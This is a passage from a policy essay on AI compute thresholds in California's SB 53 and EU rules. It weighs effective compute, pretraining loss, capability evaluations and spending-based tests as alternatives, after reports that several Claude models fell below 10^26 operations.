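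Published claims about the frontier as a whole differ far more than that. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the 10^26 threshold several orders of magnitude above current models, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 × 10^25 operations reported for GPT-4 in 2023. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10^27.

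Estimates run high, probably for a systematic reason. Outsiders often start from a model's ability and ask how much compute earlier models of that strength needed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a year-old relationship between ability and compute gives an answer six times too large. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, so a fixed threshold would come to miss models as strong as those it was written for.

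### The duties that still apply

Kaplan's statement does not exempt Anthropic from California's law. The company's revenue is far above $500 million, and one model over 10^26 operations is enough to make it a frontier developer. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that some models were over, and Nesov thinks the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, probably were.

The transparency report, incident reports and risk framework that SB 53 requires all concern frontier models. For a Claude model that took 7 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic has no duty under the act to publish a report or notify the state of an incident, though the act encourages it to report incidents. The whistleblower provisions also cover smaller models, because they protect employees who disclose dangers from a frontier developer's "foundation models", a term with no compute threshold. An Anthropic employee responsible for managing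 safety risks could therefore report a serious danger from the smaller model and be protected by the law.

In the EU, the provider of a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has the full set of duties for systemic risk. Many of the Claude models that fall below the American threshold are probably in that range.

A company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the operative parts of SB 53, however capable those models were. This case becomes more likely as developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

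### Whether to keep compute as the test

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers know it in advance, and regulators can check it against records of chips and spending. Heim and Koessler would not use compute by itself to decide what safety measures a developer must take.

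In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objects to compute thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Small recent models beat much larger old ones, and techniques applied after training or while the model answers make models more capable without being counted in the compute total. Hooker also asks how regulators should count MoE models and systems made of several models. The proposed remedies include thresholds that adjust as the field changes, such as a percentile of recent models, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

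Anthropic's disclosure supports much of this criticism. It also weakens the defence of compute as a filter, because a filter may catch some harmless models but should not miss the strongest ones. Heim and Koessler could reply that the number is wrong, not the method. A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably have caught those Claude models. A moving percentile also has a drawback, because a developer would have to know its rivals' compute to predict whether the law applied to it.

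Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) take thresholds as given and try to make them harder to evade. Their *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* sets out seven principles for counting rules, which aim to prevent gaming, avoid discouraging safety work and give consistent results across companies. Leaving safety tests out of the total, as the EU does, would serve the second aim, because a developer just under the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. Such rules would close the gaps over distillation and synthetic data, but they would not bring a model over the threshold if it is under 10^26 operations by any honest count.

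Effective compute addresses that problem by accounting for a developer's better methods, but it is not yet fit for use in a statute. When extrapolated to GPT-4's reported size and share of active experts, the joint scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives a dense equivalent of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the Ling team's law gives about 1.3 × 10^26. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the 10^26 threshold, so a court would have to choose a scaling law before it could decide whether the act applied.

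OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. Loss captures efficiency gains but misses those from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan's data show can matter a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different texts, so a legal limit would also need a common test set. Kaplan warns that limiting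 pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own.

Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors, with outside evaluators who can see the company's internal processes. These measurements come closest to what legislators care about, but the tests are expensive and give results only after training. Capability tests can therefore replace compute in deciding what a developer must do about a model, but legislators still need a cheaper test to decide beforehand which developers must run them.

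The federal proposals also differ on where to set the compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress starts at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objects that it would eventually cover start-ups and favor the richest laboratories. At the rental price assumed above, 10^25 operations cost $14 million in BF16 and half that in FP8, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Models at this level are no longer rare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, for example, took about 10^25 operations.

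In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models, and choosing which developers to regulate by features such as their spending on AI research and development. Spending is hard to hide in audited accounts and does not fall when a training method improves. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023 but would easily cover it now, regardless of how many operations each Claude model took to train.

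California's revenue test already spares smaller companies some duties, but it matters only for companies that have first crossed 10^26 operations. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 and applying the revenue test to every duty would cover the efficient Claude models and spare the start-ups Sacks worries about. It would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. The California Legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.
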